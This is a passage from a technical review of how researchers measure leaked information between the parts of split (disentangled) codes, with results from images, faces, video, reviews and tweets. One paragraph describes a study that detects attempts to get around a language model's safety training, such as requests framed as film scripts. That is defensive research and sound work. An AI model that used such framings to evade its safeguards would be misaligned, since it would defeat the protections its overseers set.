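To enforce the second requirement, Ridgeway and Mozer compare the class parts of many pairs of images, both real and recombined. Some pairs are of the same class and others are of different classes. The loss estimates the probability that a randomly chosen pair of different classes is more similar than a randomly chosen pair of the same class. It is zero if every same-class pair is more similar than every different-class pair.

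Like the reverse cycle, this method re-encodes recombined images, but it checks their class parts instead of their residual parts. The loss updates both the decoder and the residual encoder, and a change to either can be enough to reduce it. In the toy model above, setting b to zero would completely satisfy the second requirement, even if z still contained the digit.

Ridgeway and Mozer compared leakage filtering with predictability minimization, which is meant to remove the leak from the code. In that method, a network learns to predict the class part from the mean and variance of the residual part, while the residual encoder learns to make the prediction fail.

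To compare the methods, they trained a new classifier only on recombined MNIST digits and tested it on real ones. This classifier needs training images that show the right digit in varied handwriting. Both methods improved on a model that used neither, and leakage filtering worked better. It also outperformed a model whose class part came from an ordinary ten-digit classifier. Leakage filtering was easier to tune as well, because its results changed little once the weights of its two loss terms were high enough.

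Predictability minimization removed information from the code. As Ridgeway and Mozer increased the weight of its loss, a newly trained probe became less accurate at predicting the digit from the residual part. They do not report the same test for leakage filtering, so its better images could come from a residual part with less class information, a decoder that uses that information less, or both.

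### When an unused leak matters

If the aim is to recombine images, only the decoder's output matters. A classifier trained on recombined digits receives the images, not the code, so it cannot use leaked information that the decoder ignores. Removing the leak may even be counterproductive if it makes the images worse.

A leak that the decoder ignores is more serious if another network will take the residual part as its input. For example, a network that diagnoses disease from the residual part trains on it much as a probe would, so it can learn to use leaked information about the patient's sex even if the original decoder didn't.

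The same is true of an attacker. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, consider services that compute a code on the user's device and send it to a remote server. They assume the attacker can see the code and can run the encoder on other labelled images to train a probe.

In one experiment, a network learned to recognize gender in photographs of 500 people. It only had to choose between two labels, but a probe on its last internal code identified the person 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for always naming the most common person. Although the code was not split, the network had retained far more about identity than its task required.

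Song and Shmatikov then tried to remove the identity from the code. Adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy only to 30.23%. A method that penalizes information about the image and the identity lowered it to 10.61%, with a loss of about one point in gender recognition. But they developed a stronger attack, which learns to translate the censored code into the internal code of a network trained to recognize people. This attack raised the accuracy from 10.61% to 16.40%.

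Removal worked better on photographs of places, where the task was to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes and the attacker tried to identify which of 365 scene types each photograph showed. The same information penalty reduced the probe's accuracy from 31.03% to 2.29%, close to the 1.37% expected from guessing. The stronger attack reached only 3.10%.

A model may be able to combine a cleaner code with sharper images. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that VAEs tend to produce blurrier images than adversarial methods. They suggest training their cycle-consistent model first, then training the decoder further with both an adversarial loss and the reverse loss. If the encoder stays frozen during the second stage, the original images keep the same codes and therefore the same probe scores.

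The two aims can still conflict. When Ridgeway and Mozer swapped parts between photographs of faces, their model sometimes transferred glasses along with the pose and lighting. Whether someone wears glasses is fairly consistent across photographs of the same person, so a residual part that records glasses also helps identify people. Removing all information about identity would also remove information about glasses, even if the user wanted to transfer them.

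## Testing both parts: cars, faces and video

Even if the residual part contains no information about the class, the class part may still encode pose, lighting or expression, which belong in the residual part. Two-way probing therefore also tests whether a probe can predict a residual factor, such as pose, from the class part.

Two versions of one paper show how much testing both parts can add. *Latent Optimization for Non-adversarial Representation Disentanglement* (Gabbay and Hoshen, 2019), an early version, reported only how well a classifier identified objects from the residual part. On photographs of toys, it credited its own method and two earlier ones with "near perfect disentanglement". In the final version, a classifier also predicted each toy's orientation from the class part. It was right 78% and 79% of the time for the two earlier methods, where chance is about 5%.

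### What a probe of the class part needs

This second test needs labels for the residual factors, which computer-rendered images include. Cars3D shows each of 183 car models from 24 directions at 4 elevations, so a probe can try to predict which of the 96 views an image shows.

Photographs of celebrities have no pose labels, so Gabbay and Hoshen predicted the positions of facial landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth, from the class part. A larger error then suggests less leakage. They give no baseline, such as the error from always predicting each landmark's average position, so the errors rank the methods but don't show how close any of them is to zero leakage. Faces also differ in shape, so even a class part that recorded only identity would predict landmarks somewhat better than the average position does.

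### How LORD separates the parts

Gabbay and Hoshen's method, LORD, starts without an encoder. It gives each class a vector of 256 numbers and each training image a residual vector of 128 numbers, all random at first. Gradient descent then adjusts these vectors together with the decoder's weights, a procedure known as latent optimization. The loss to minimise is

Σᵢ [ d(Dec(zᵢ + noise, e_class(i)), xᵢ) + λ‖zᵢ‖² ]

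Here zᵢ is the residual vector of image xᵢ, e_class(i) is the vector of its class, and d measures how much two images differ in the features of a network trained on image recognition. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and λ is 0.001.

All 96 views of a car share one class vector, so the vector cannot change with the view. At this stage, a classifier that predicts the view from the class vectors of the training images is therefore guaranteed to score at chance.

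The noise and the penalty on large values discourage class information in the residual part. LORD keeps the noise fixed, whereas a VAE's encoder can nearly switch it off in a few coordinates. A coordinate in LORD can therefore carry more information only by taking larger values, which raises the penalty.

This limit alone is too loose to exclude the class. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a coordinate with an average squared value of P carries at most ½ log2(1 + P) bits. On Cars3D, the penalty before weighting was about 56. If that is the average squared length of a residual vector, its 128 coordinates together could carry up to 34 bits. Identifying the view takes 6.6 bits and identifying one of the 163 training cars takes 7.3, so both would fit. But the class vector already supplies the car, so recording it again in the residual vector would add to the penalty without improving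 the image.

New images have no learned vectors, so a second stage trains two encoders to reproduce the vectors from the first stage. The loss also measures how well the decoder reconstructs each image from the encoders' output. One pass through each encoder then gives the code of a new image.

### Results in both directions

Gabbay and Hoshen compared LORD with four other methods, including Cycle-VAE, ML-VAE and DrNet. Cycle-VAE is the cycle-consistent model of Jha and colleagues. ML-VAE is a VAE that learns from groups of images of the same class. DrNet uses adversarial training on the codes and a loss that makes the class parts of codes from the same object similar. Each toy class in this experiment is one combination of toy, lighting and camera elevation, which leaves only the orientation for the residual part.

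| Method | Cars: class from residual part | Cars: view from class part | Toys: class from residual part | Toys: orientation from class part | Faces: class from residual part | Faces: landmark error from class part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and colleagues | 91% | 82% | 36% | 37% | 9% | 3.59 |
| Cycle-VAE | 8% | 80% | 27% | 79% | 14% | 3.14 |
| ML-VAE | 77% | 96% | 90% | 93% | 17% | 3.98 |
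| DrNet | 26% | 68% | under 1% | 78% | 3% | 3.23 |
| LORD | under 1% | 1% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% | 4.75 |
| Chance | under 1% | 1% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% | not given |

On the cars, Cycle-VAE ranks second when only the residual part is tested, but a classifier can predict the view from its class part 80% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the class part must contain at least 4.5 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the view. The 8% accuracy in predicting the car from the residual part guarantees only about 0.2 bits of leakage there. DrNet's results on the toys are an even clearer case, with no detectable leak in one direction and 78% accuracy in the other. ML-VAE leaks heavily in both directions on cars and toys.

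LORD scores at chance in both directions on both datasets. Empty codes would also score at chance, so the test also needs evidence that each part contains what it should. Gabbay and Hoshen report that, for every method, classifiers predicted the class from the class part and the residual labels from the residual part very accurately, but give no figures.

"Under 1%" is also a loose limit when there are many classes. With 1,000 people in the test, chance is 0.1%, so a probe that scored 0.9% would be at nine times chance, but the table would still list it as "under 1%".

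### Which images the classifier used

Gabbay and Hoshen do not say which images they used to train the classifier and which they used to test it. This matters because they held out whole classes (20 of the 183 cars and 1,000 of the 10,177 celebrities) when training the model.

The stated chance level for cars, under 1%, fits a probe that chose among the 163 training cars or all 183, with some views of each car set aside for testing. In either case, the model had already learned most of the cars. A probe that chose among only the 20 held-out cars would have a chance accuracy of 5%. A probe trained on the other 163 cars and tested on the held-out ones would score zero for every method, because it could not choose the correct car, and the 91% in the table rules this out.

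For the faces, chance is 0.1% among the 1,000 held-out people and 0.01% among the 9,177 training people, and both would appear as "under 1%". The code that Gabbay and Hoshen released doesn't show which group the classifier was tested on. Its instructions explain how to split a dataset by class or by image and how to run both stages of training, but they don't cover the classifier. LORD's result on faces is therefore not firm evidence about people outside the training set.

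*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), which measures how much identity standard image encoders reveal, avoids this ambiguity. It uses 20 images per person and puts different people in the training, validation and test sets (320, 80 and 80). It also varies the attacker's supervision, using 1, 4 or 16 examples. The directions that best revealed identity were nearly the same in two separate collections of faces, so a linear leak found on known people may well extend to new ones. However, these encoders don't split their codes, and training a residual part to hide the identities of known people could break that pattern.

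### Good transfers from leaky codes

Gabbay and Hoshen also replaced or removed parts of LORD and repeated the test on cars. The transfer error in the table measures how much a swapped image differs from the dataset's rendering of that car in that view.

| Source of the codes in training | Limit on the residual part | Transfer error | Class from residual part | View from class part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
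| Learned vectors (full LORD) | fixed noise | 0.078 | under 1% | 1% |
| Learned class vectors, residual encoder | fixed noise | 0.079 | 22% | 1% |
| Learned class vectors, residual encoder | KL penalty | 0.095 | 93% | 1% |
| Encoders for both parts | fixed noise | 0.082 | 92% | 97% |
| Encoders for both parts | KL penalty | 0.094 | 95% | 96% |
| Learned vectors | none | 0.095 | 10% | 1% |
| Learned vectors, no second stage | fixed noise | 0.175 | 11% | 50% |

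When both parts have encoders and the noise is fixed, each part contains almost all the information about the other's labels, but the transfer error rises only from 0.078 to 0.082. This is still below DrNet's 0.095, although DrNet leaks less in both directions. Swapped images are therefore poor evidence of what the codes contain, as they were for the models whose decoders ignored a leak.

The training procedure probably explains why the view stays in the class part. In these versions, Gabbay and Hoshen averaged the class parts of images of the same car within each training batch. If each class part is a description of the car plus a small offset for the view, averaging largely cancels the offsets. The decoder then learns to take the view from the residual part, and training does little to make the encoder remove the offsets.

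The loss is also a poor guide to leakage. The model with a residual encoder and fixed noise reached a lower total loss than full LORD on the training cars (13.34 against 13.94) and a slightly lower one on the test cars. But a classifier could identify the car from its residual part 22% of the time. Gabbay and Hoshen attribute LORD's advantage to a bias in latent optimization. A random residual vector starts out unrelated to the class, unlike the output of an untrained encoder.

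The last row of the table shows a leak that appears only with new images. Without the second stage, the only way to encode a new image is to freeze the decoder and optimise both vectors until the decoder reproduces the image. The class vector is then fitted to one view instead of 96, so it can adapt to that view. A probe predicts the view from the class vector with 50% accuracy. The 11% for the car is harder to interpret, because chance would be 5% if the probe chose among the 20 held-out cars.

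LORD also depends on having a label for every image. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words*, a later paper by Gabbay, Cohen and Hoshen, adapts LORD to a set of rendered shapes in which only 1,000 images have labels for the attributes of interest. A linear probe recovered the floor color from LORD's residual part with 96% accuracy and the wall color with 87%, where chance is 10%. An unlabeled image has no class vector to share, so little prevents its residual part from encoding the colors. The paper's own method uses classifiers to fill in the missing labels, and the probe's accuracy on its residual part was 11% for floor color and 12% for wall color.

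### Video: constant and changing parts

Like Li and Mandt's speech model, some video models split the code into one constant vector and a series of changing ones, without using class labels. For a video of a face, the constant vector should describe the person, and the changing vectors, one per frame, should describe the expression.

In *Sequential Disentanglement by Extracting Static Information From A Single Sequence Element*, Berman, Naiman and colleagues (2024) compute the class part from the first frame only, so it cannot record how the face moves later. Before computing the residual part, they subtract the first frame's features from those of the later frames. This subtraction should remove whatever stays constant.

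To measure the result, they define a leakage gap for each part, which is the accuracy on the label the part should contain minus the accuracy on the label it should not contain. For the class part, this is

gap = accuracy on identity − accuracy on expression

and for the residual part the two terms change places. The gap guards against rewarding an empty code. When Berman and colleagues removed both the subtraction and a special loss for the first frame, the expression accuracy for the class part was 17.86%, close to the chance level of 16.66%. But the identity accuracy was only 10.94%, so the gap was negative.

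The tests used MUG, a collection of about 3,500 clips in which 52 people show six expressions, and measured each accuracy in two ways. In the first, the decoder generates a video from one part of a real clip's code and a randomly drawn replacement for the other part. A classifier trained on real clips, called the judge, labels that video. In the second, new probes are trained on 80% of the codes and predict the labels of the remaining 20%. C-DSVAE and SPYL are earlier models.

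| Method | Measured on | Identity from class part | Expression from class part | Gap | Expression from residual part | Identity from residual part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-DSVAE | generated video | 99.12% | 29.90% | 69.2 | 81.16% | 3.75% | 77.4 |
| SPYL | generated video | 99.45% | 27.65% | 71.8 | 85.71% | 3.63% | 82.1 |
| Berman and colleagues | generated video | 99.42% | 20.85% | 78.6 | 86.90% | 2.89% | 84.0 |
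| C-DSVAE | codes | 98.75% | 76.25% | 22.5 | 82.50% | 26.25% | 56.3 |
| SPYL | codes | 98.12% | 68.75% | 29.4 | 85.62% | 10.00% | 75.6 |
| Berman and colleagues | codes | 99.35% | 45.06% | 54.3 | 85.51% | 11.36% | 74.2 |

The measured leakage depends more on the choice of measurement than on the choice of model. For C-DSVAE, the judge recognises the original expression in 29.90% of the videos generated from the class part, but a probe predicts it correctly from the class part 76.25% of the time. The decoder evidently gets most of its information about expression from the residual part and leaves the copy in the class part unused.

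The model of Berman and colleagues reduces that hidden leak but does not remove it. The reduction is clear, since the standard deviations of the probe scores for expression are only about four points. If the six expressions are equally common, a probe accuracy of 45.06% still implies at least 0.32 bits of information about the expression, compared with 1.24 bits for C-DSVAE. A single frame of a smiling person shows the smile, so a class part computed from one frame can still encode it. In the other direction, SPYL has a slightly larger gap on the codes, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

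A further experiment supports the reason for using a single frame. When Berman and colleagues drew a new random frame for each training batch, the judge's accuracy on expression rose from 20.85% to 29.45%. Using the middle or last frame throughout gave about 22%. They conclude that seeing different frames of the same clip lets information that changes over time into the class part.

The two gaps have different maximums. With six expressions and 52 people, the maximum is 83.3 points for the class part and 98.1 for the residual part. Confusion between expressions lowers the second figure. The judge mixed up fear and surprise in about 35% of cases, partly because some people look much the same in both.

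The judge can also mark a correct video as wrong. *DiffSDA*, a diffusion model from 2025, did no better than earlier methods on MUG, although it outperformed them on other video collections. An analysis of its failures suggests that the judge relies partly on who the person is when it predicts the expression, so it can misread the original expression when it appears on a new person. Fresh probes avoid this problem because they never see the generated video.

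*DiViD* (2025), a method for splitting video codes with a diffusion model, also includes a two-way test on frozen codes. One small classifier predicts the action from the class part, and another predicts the person from the residual part. The mean of the two accuracies is the average leakage, which *DiViD* lowers by about 14 percentage points. In one of the paper's examples, SPYL was supposed to combine one person's appearance with another's movement, but it reproduced the second video, person included. A test of the action alone would have counted this as a success because the action was correct.

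An average can hide a one-sided leak, because accuracies of 5% and 45% have the same average as two accuracies of 25%. The problem grows with the number of factors. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) is a benchmark for sequences with more than two factors. A code with a separate part for each of five factors would need 20 cross-tests, one for each pair of a part and a factor it should not contain.

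### Whether zero leakage is the right aim

In Cars3D, every car appears in the same 96 views, so knowing the view doesn't help identify the car. With a perfect split, classifiers that predict the car from the view part of the code and the view from the car part can therefore both score at chance. Photographs of people are rarely so balanced. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs of Ana, who smiles in 80 of them, and 100 of Ben, who smiles in 30.

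| | Smiling | Not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 |
| Ben | 30 | 70 |

If the residual part records only the smile, a probe can guess Ana for every smile and Ben otherwise, and be right 150 times out of 200, or 75%, where chance is 50%. A probe can predict the smile equally well from a class part that records only the person. The smile and the person share 0.19 bits of mutual information, so a residual part that fully records the smile must contain at least that much information about the person, and removing it would remove part of the smile.

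A fairer baseline in such cases is the accuracy of a classifier given the true residual labels instead of the code. In this example, if the aim is to edit photographs, 75% accuracy from the residual part would not be a concern, but 90% would show that the code contains something else about the person. If the aim is to guarantee anonymity, chance is still the right baseline, because an attacker can use the smile too.

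*An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* takes a similar position on real photographs, where attributes are often correlated. Age, for example, goes together with hair color and facial hair. The paper therefore aims to edit one attribute realistically with minimal change to the others, rather than learn statistically independent codes. A method that ignores these correlations can still be affected by them. When the adapted version of LORD added a beard to a woman's face, it tended to change her gender as well.

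Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, keep some leakage on purpose. They split a language model's internal activations into one vector for the goal of a prompt and another for its framing, such as a request presented as a film script. Unusual framing vectors help detect attempts to get around the model's safety training. Farzam and colleagues argue that zero leakage would mean any goal could be combined with any framing to make a coherent prompt, which is not true of real prompts. They also argue that forcing leakage too low can discard information about the goal, the framing and how the two interact.

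The training loss therefore includes an adjustable penalty on the average squared inner product of the two vectors, E[⟨v_A, v_B⟩²]. This penalty measures alignment, and vectors that are not aligned can still share information. For example, if the goal is a number g, the vectors (g, 0) and (0, g) always have an inner product of zero, yet each reveals the goal completely. The argument for tolerating dependence is sound, but measuring how much remains would still require a probe.

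Liu, Thermos and colleagues (2020) give evidence in *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement* that partial separation can improve performance on a task. They studied three image models that encode an image's layout as a spatial map and its appearance as a vector. They changed parts of each model and compared its performance with the distance correlation between map and vector, which ranges from 0 for independent variables to 1. They describe a "sweet spot" between separation and performance, which is easiest to see in a model that locates people's joints in fashion photographs.

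| Version | Distance correlation | Similarity to true landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| New decoder, no Gaussian constraint on the map | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| New decoder | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Original | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| One appearance vector for the whole image | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| No requirement that the map move with the image | 0.76 | 0.47 |

Performance peaks at a middle level of separation, but the versions also differ in design. A map that doesn't have to move with the image is worse for locating joints, however much it reveals about appearance. The results on heart scans have a similar weakness. With labels for only 1.5% of the scans, a more flexible decoder raised the segmentation score from 0.62 to 0.75, while the distance correlation rose only from 0.49 to 0.52. The decoder could account for the gain. Liu and colleagues also found that the appearance vector contained almost no information about the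 scans, and that all versions performed about equally well with full labels. Their experiments show that the most separated version is often not the most useful one, but they do not isolate leakage as the cause.

*FixTalk* (2025), which animates a portrait with the movements from a separate "driving" video, gives a more direct example of a useful leak. In its baseline model, the movement features also carried identity, so the portrait's face shape shifted towards that of the person in the driving video. When the portrait and the video showed the same person, the leak improved the animation, because the driving frame supplied details that the portrait lacked. *FixTalk* traces most of this information to particular layers of the network and uses the features of one layer to render extreme poses and expressions more accurately.

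## Text and speech: retrained probes and new samples

An encoder can leak class information that the classifier it trains against fails to detect, if it changes the code faster than the classifier can adapt, as in the example of the swapped threes and eights. Experiments on text and speech show how much of this information a newly trained probe can recover. They also show the opposite problem, where a probe detects a leak in one collection of data but fails on the next.

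### How a moving code hides information

The reconstruction error does not fix where each input's code lies, so the encoder is free to move it. *DisUnknown* (Xiang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an encoder whose last layer is linear and a decoder whose first layer is linear. Multiplying the encoder's output by an invertible matrix M and the decoder's input by M⁻¹ changes every code but leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The encoder can therefore confuse a classifier by transforming the code instead of removing the information.

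Suppose a residual part has two numbers, with class A near (1, 0) and class B near (−1, 0). The classifier learns to use the sign of the first number. If the encoder then rotates the code a quarter turn, class A lies near (0, 1) and class B near (0, −1). The first number is now noise, so the classifier's accuracy drops to 50%. By the time the classifier has learned to use the second number, the encoder may have rotated the code again. Throughout, a new classifier trained on the current code would score close to 100%.

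Xiang and colleagues reduce this movement by training the classifier on decoded images instead of codes. The decoder combines the residual part of a real image with a randomly chosen class label, and the classifier is trained to predict the original image's class from the result. The reconstruction error keeps decoded images close to the training images, so they cannot move as freely as codes.

*DisUnknown* also changes the encoder's objective. Usually the encoder maximises the classifier's loss, which has no upper limit, so it can raise the loss more by making the classifier very wrong about a few images than by making all images equally hard to classify. Here it instead minimises a weighted version of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. This puts the most pressure on images that the classifier still recognises.

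Xiang and colleagues measured the movement by training their model on rendered chairs, encoding the whole test set every 10,000 training steps, and calculating how far each image's code had moved since the previous measurement. Both changes reduced the movement. The experiment supports the idea that codes drift during adversarial training, but it does not measure how much class information the drift hides. Measuring that would require training a new probe at each stage.

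A classifier that receives images can miss a leak because the decoder may not use the leaked information, as in the model of Szabó and colleagues. The decoder can even help the encoder to hide the leak. Xiang and colleagues considered giving the decoder an average of all the label codes instead of a random label. They point out that the decoder could detect this unusual input and produce a malformed image, which the classifier could not identify whatever the residual part contained.

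### Weak adversaries and the wrong bound

In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), Moyer, Gao and colleagues retrained an adversarial method by Xie and colleagues on US census records of 45,222 people. The code was supposed to hide each person's gender. The classifier trained alongside the encoder predicted gender badly, but a newly trained three-layer probe was right 88.8% of the time. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 67.5% of the time.

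Moyer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak or badly trained adversaries, not to drift in the code. They add that the encoder and adversary can get stuck in a poor solution together. Their experiment therefore confirms that the training-time classifier is unreliable, but not that drift is the cause. They also failed to reproduce the much better result that Xie and colleagues reported, and concede that they may have built a stronger probe by accident.

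Probe strength mattered for another method in the comparison, the autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues, which uses no adversary. Moyer and colleagues reproduced its published figure with logistic regression, but with the three-layer probe they recovered gender from its codes 88.2% of the time.

Information theory explains why a defeated adversary proves so little. As with any probe, its loss gives only a lower bound on the class information in the code. An encoder that raises the adversary's loss pushes this bound towards zero, but the information itself can stay where it was. Moyer and colleagues therefore penalise an upper bound instead. They start from an identity that holds because the encoder computes the code Z from the input X alone:

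I(Z;Y) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|Y)

The last term is the information that the code adds about the input once the class is known. If a code contains 10 bits about an image of a digit, and 8 of them would be new to someone who knows the digit, the other 2 bits are about the digit. To reduce this class information, Moyer and colleagues penalise all information the code contains about the input, but give the decoder the class label. Class information in the code then adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

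On the census records, the same three-layer probe recovered gender from their codes 77.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 11 points lower than with the adversarial method's codes, but still 10 points higher than always guessing the more common gender.

A fresh probe rules out two explanations for a low score other than a lack of leakage. The encoder is frozen, so it cannot adapt to the probe, and the probe can train until it stops improving. If the fresh probe has the same architecture as the adversary but scores higher, the difference must come from the training, not from a more powerful network. Larger fresh probes can then test whether the architecture was also too weak.

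### Sentiment in a split text code

*Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer* (John, Bahuleyan and Mou, 2018) probed both parts of a split code for sentences from customer reviews. The class is the sentiment, positive or negative. The class part has 8 numbers, and the residual part, which should describe what the review is about, has 128.

John and colleagues add four losses to an autoencoder. A classifier loss trains the class part to predict the sentence's sentiment, and an adversarial loss discourages the residual part from predicting it. The other two losses train the residual part to predict the sentence's words and discourage the class part from doing so. These words exclude common function words and terms from a sentiment list, so "waitress" counts as content but "excellent" does not.

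The Yelp dataset had 444,101 reviews for training and 126,670 for testing, and the Amazon dataset had 559,142 for training and 2,000 for testing. The table shows how accurately the probes predicted sentiment for an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE.

| Code given to the probe | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, VAE | Amazon, ordinary | Amazon, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common label) | 60.2% | 60.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
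| Residual part | 65.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Class part | 97.4% | 97.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Both parts | 97.4% | 97.4% | 81.9% | 81.0% |

On Amazon, a probe on the residual part beats guessing the majority label by 16 points for the ordinary autoencoder and 18 for the VAE. This is more than half the gain of about 30 points from the class part. John and colleagues describe the residual part as only slightly better than guessing, which understates these results. By Fano's inequality, the ordinary autoencoder's residual part contains at least 0.09 bits about the sentiment, compared with at least 0.32 bits for its class part.

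The leak was not visible in plots of the residual parts. On Yelp, positive and negative sentences looked thoroughly mixed, as digits had in the plots by Jha and colleagues. The adversary may also have failed to detect the leak, because it was a single linear layer. Training against it did not push the encoder to remove information that only a nonlinear classifier could use.

The VAE leaked more than the ordinary autoencoder on both datasets, although the noise in its code should discourage leakage. The very low weight on its KL penalty, 0.03, may partly explain the leakage. The VAE was still better at changing a sentence's sentiment. A separate classifier found the intended sentiment in 93.4% of its rewritten Yelp reviews, compared with 88.3% for the ordinary autoencoder. As with images, a successful swap is therefore poor evidence that the residual part is free of leaked information.

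Some of the leak may be legitimate, for example if people mention managers mostly when they complain. A classifier trained on the same neutral words would be a fairer baseline than always guessing the most common label.

### Author attributes after adversarial removal

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, made the most direct comparison between an adversary and a fresh probe. They trained encoders on tweets for one of two tasks, predicting whether a removed emoji was positive or negative, or predicting whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The code was supposed to hide the author's race, gender or age. Because the code is a single vector, all of it serves as the residual part.

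The data came from two collections:

- For race, they used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development. The labels are themselves predictions, based on the author's location and the words in the tweet.
- For gender and age, they used 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, from a collection with 436 users and up to 1,000 tweets each. The collection's creators had labelled the users by hand with the help of LinkedIn profiles.

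Each attribute had two equally common values, so chance accuracy was 50%. The adversary and the fresh probe had the same architecture, training tweets and development set.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Fresh probe, no adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% | Fresh probe, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 1.0 points | 56.0% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 3.9 points | 63.1% |
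| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 58.5% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 0.4 points | 57.3% |

For gender, adversarial training lowered the fresh probe's accuracy by only 1.6 points, even though the adversary's accuracy was within half a point of chance, which would normally suggest complete removal. Adversarial training worked better for race, but the probe still recovered some information about race in both tasks.

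The remaining leaks are small when measured in bits. Even 63.1% accuracy guarantees a leak of only 0.05 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to determine the attribute. The leaks could still matter if someone has many tweets by the same author, because weak evidence from each tweet can add up.

Elazar and Goldberg considered whether the encoder had learned to hide the attribute only in its own training tweets. They trained new probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The accuracies ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the encoder had not fully removed the attribute even from the tweets it was trained on. In the sentiment task, they also tested on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training. The accuracy for race was 59.7% on these tweets, compared with 56.0% on the original development set.

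Stronger adversaries reduced leakage only in some cases. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, groups of up to five adversaries, and different values of λ, the weight of the adversarial signal in training the encoder. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten adversaries, the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

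Increasing λ could make the leak worse. In the sentiment task, raising it from 1 to 3 brought the adversary's accuracy to within 0.1 points of chance, but the fresh probe's accuracy at predicting race rose from 56.0% to 60.2%. An encoder that moves its code more during training could produce this pattern, although Elazar and Goldberg did not measure movement.

Their analysis suggests that rare words are another cause of leakage. They ran the sentiment experiment ten times and collected the tweets for which almost every probe correctly predicted the writer's race. These tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes disagreed. The encoder has few opportunities to remove a word's association with one group if the word occurs only a few times in training, so such a leak can survive even if the adversary keeps up with changes in the code.

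### The same probes on new samples

A probe can also overstate a leak if a random split puts tweets by the same person in both the training and test sets, because it may recognise the person, just as it might recognise a toy. If it recognised who wrote 20% of the test tweets and guessed at random on the rest, it would score 60% without having learned anything general about how men and women write. The code would still reveal something about the people who wrote the tweets, which matters for privacy, but the probe would do no better than chance on tweets by new people.

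Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, tested whether the gender and age probes worked on new people and new kinds of text. They repeated the mention experiments and set aside 10,000 tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data. They also tested the probes, without retraining them, on two other collections of tweets and on blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts.

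In the table, "plain" means an encoder without adversarial training.

| Test data | Age, plain | Age, adversarial | Gender, plain | Gender, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.86% | 53.45% | 56.79% | 53.74% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.92% | 52.57% |
| Crowdflower tweets | – | – | 51.63% | 50.74% |
| Blogs | 50.63% | 55.12% | 50.85% | 49.95% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03% | 50.26% | 50.44% | 49.28% |
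| Social media posts | 50.32% | 50.16% | 50.34% | 48.34% |

Most of the scores outside the original collection are close to chance, including those for the plain encoders, which were not trained to hide anything. The age probe for the plain encoder fell from 67.86% to about 51% or less. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on correlations specific to one sample, and that the detected leak would not bias a model's decisions on new samples.

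Testing on new authors accounts for little of the fall in the probes' scores. After adversarial training, the replicated probes scored about 54.6% for gender and 54.7% for age on the original development set, and only about a point less on new authors from the same collection. The larger drop came when the collection changed.

A few scores do not fit a complete failure to generalise. The age probe scored 55.12% on 8,000 blog texts, higher than on its home collection and about nine standard errors above chance. The gender probe scored 52.57% on the 49,600 tweets by 100 other authors, which would be 11 standard errors above chance if the tweets were independent. They are not independent, because each author contributed hundreds, so a few unusual authors could shift the result considerably. On social media posts, the gender probe scored 48.34%, more than three standard errors below chance by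 the same calculation, and a score reliably below chance also reveals information.

### Two explanations for the failed transfer

One explanation, given by Barrett and colleagues, is that the probe had learned quirks of its sample. They distinguish features that indicate gender in most contexts, such as the phrase "as a mother", from features that do so only in a certain kind of text, and from patterns that arise by chance in a finite dataset. Chance patterns in the training tweets should not help with new authors, so the scores of 53% to 54% on those authors suggest that at least some of the features held across the original collection. But 10,000 tweets could come from only a few dozen people, which makes this evidence weaker than the number of tweets suggests.

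Barrett and colleagues also asked 28 people to judge each writer's gender from tweets that the probes had classified correctly with high confidence. The people could not do so reliably. This fits with the probes using no obvious signs of gender, but a network can use patterns that people don't notice.

The other explanation is that the code still contained gender or age in the new texts, but in a different form. An encoder trained on tweets may respond quite differently to the long sentences of a blog, and a probe trained on the codes of tweets would then be fitted to the wrong pattern. The old/new design can miss even a strong leak of this kind, as it can in Hadad and colleagues' tests on new toys.

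These results do not show which explanation is correct, because Barrett and colleagues did not train a fresh probe on codes from the new collections. They could have trained one on blogs by some authors and tested it on blogs by others. A score near 50% would support the first explanation, and a clearly higher score would show that the original probe had missed a leak. The experiment shows only that one particular probe does not transfer, which is not enough to support the claim that the leak would not affect decisions on new samples.

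A second control would be to train a classifier on the original tweets and test it on the blogs. If this classifier also failed, the signs of gender in the text must differ between the two collections, and the encoder would not have caused the probe's failure.

Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, which had leaked the most. The race labels depend partly on the words in each tweet, so tweets may carry a more stable signal of race, through dialect, than of gender.

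### What voice anonymization leaves behind

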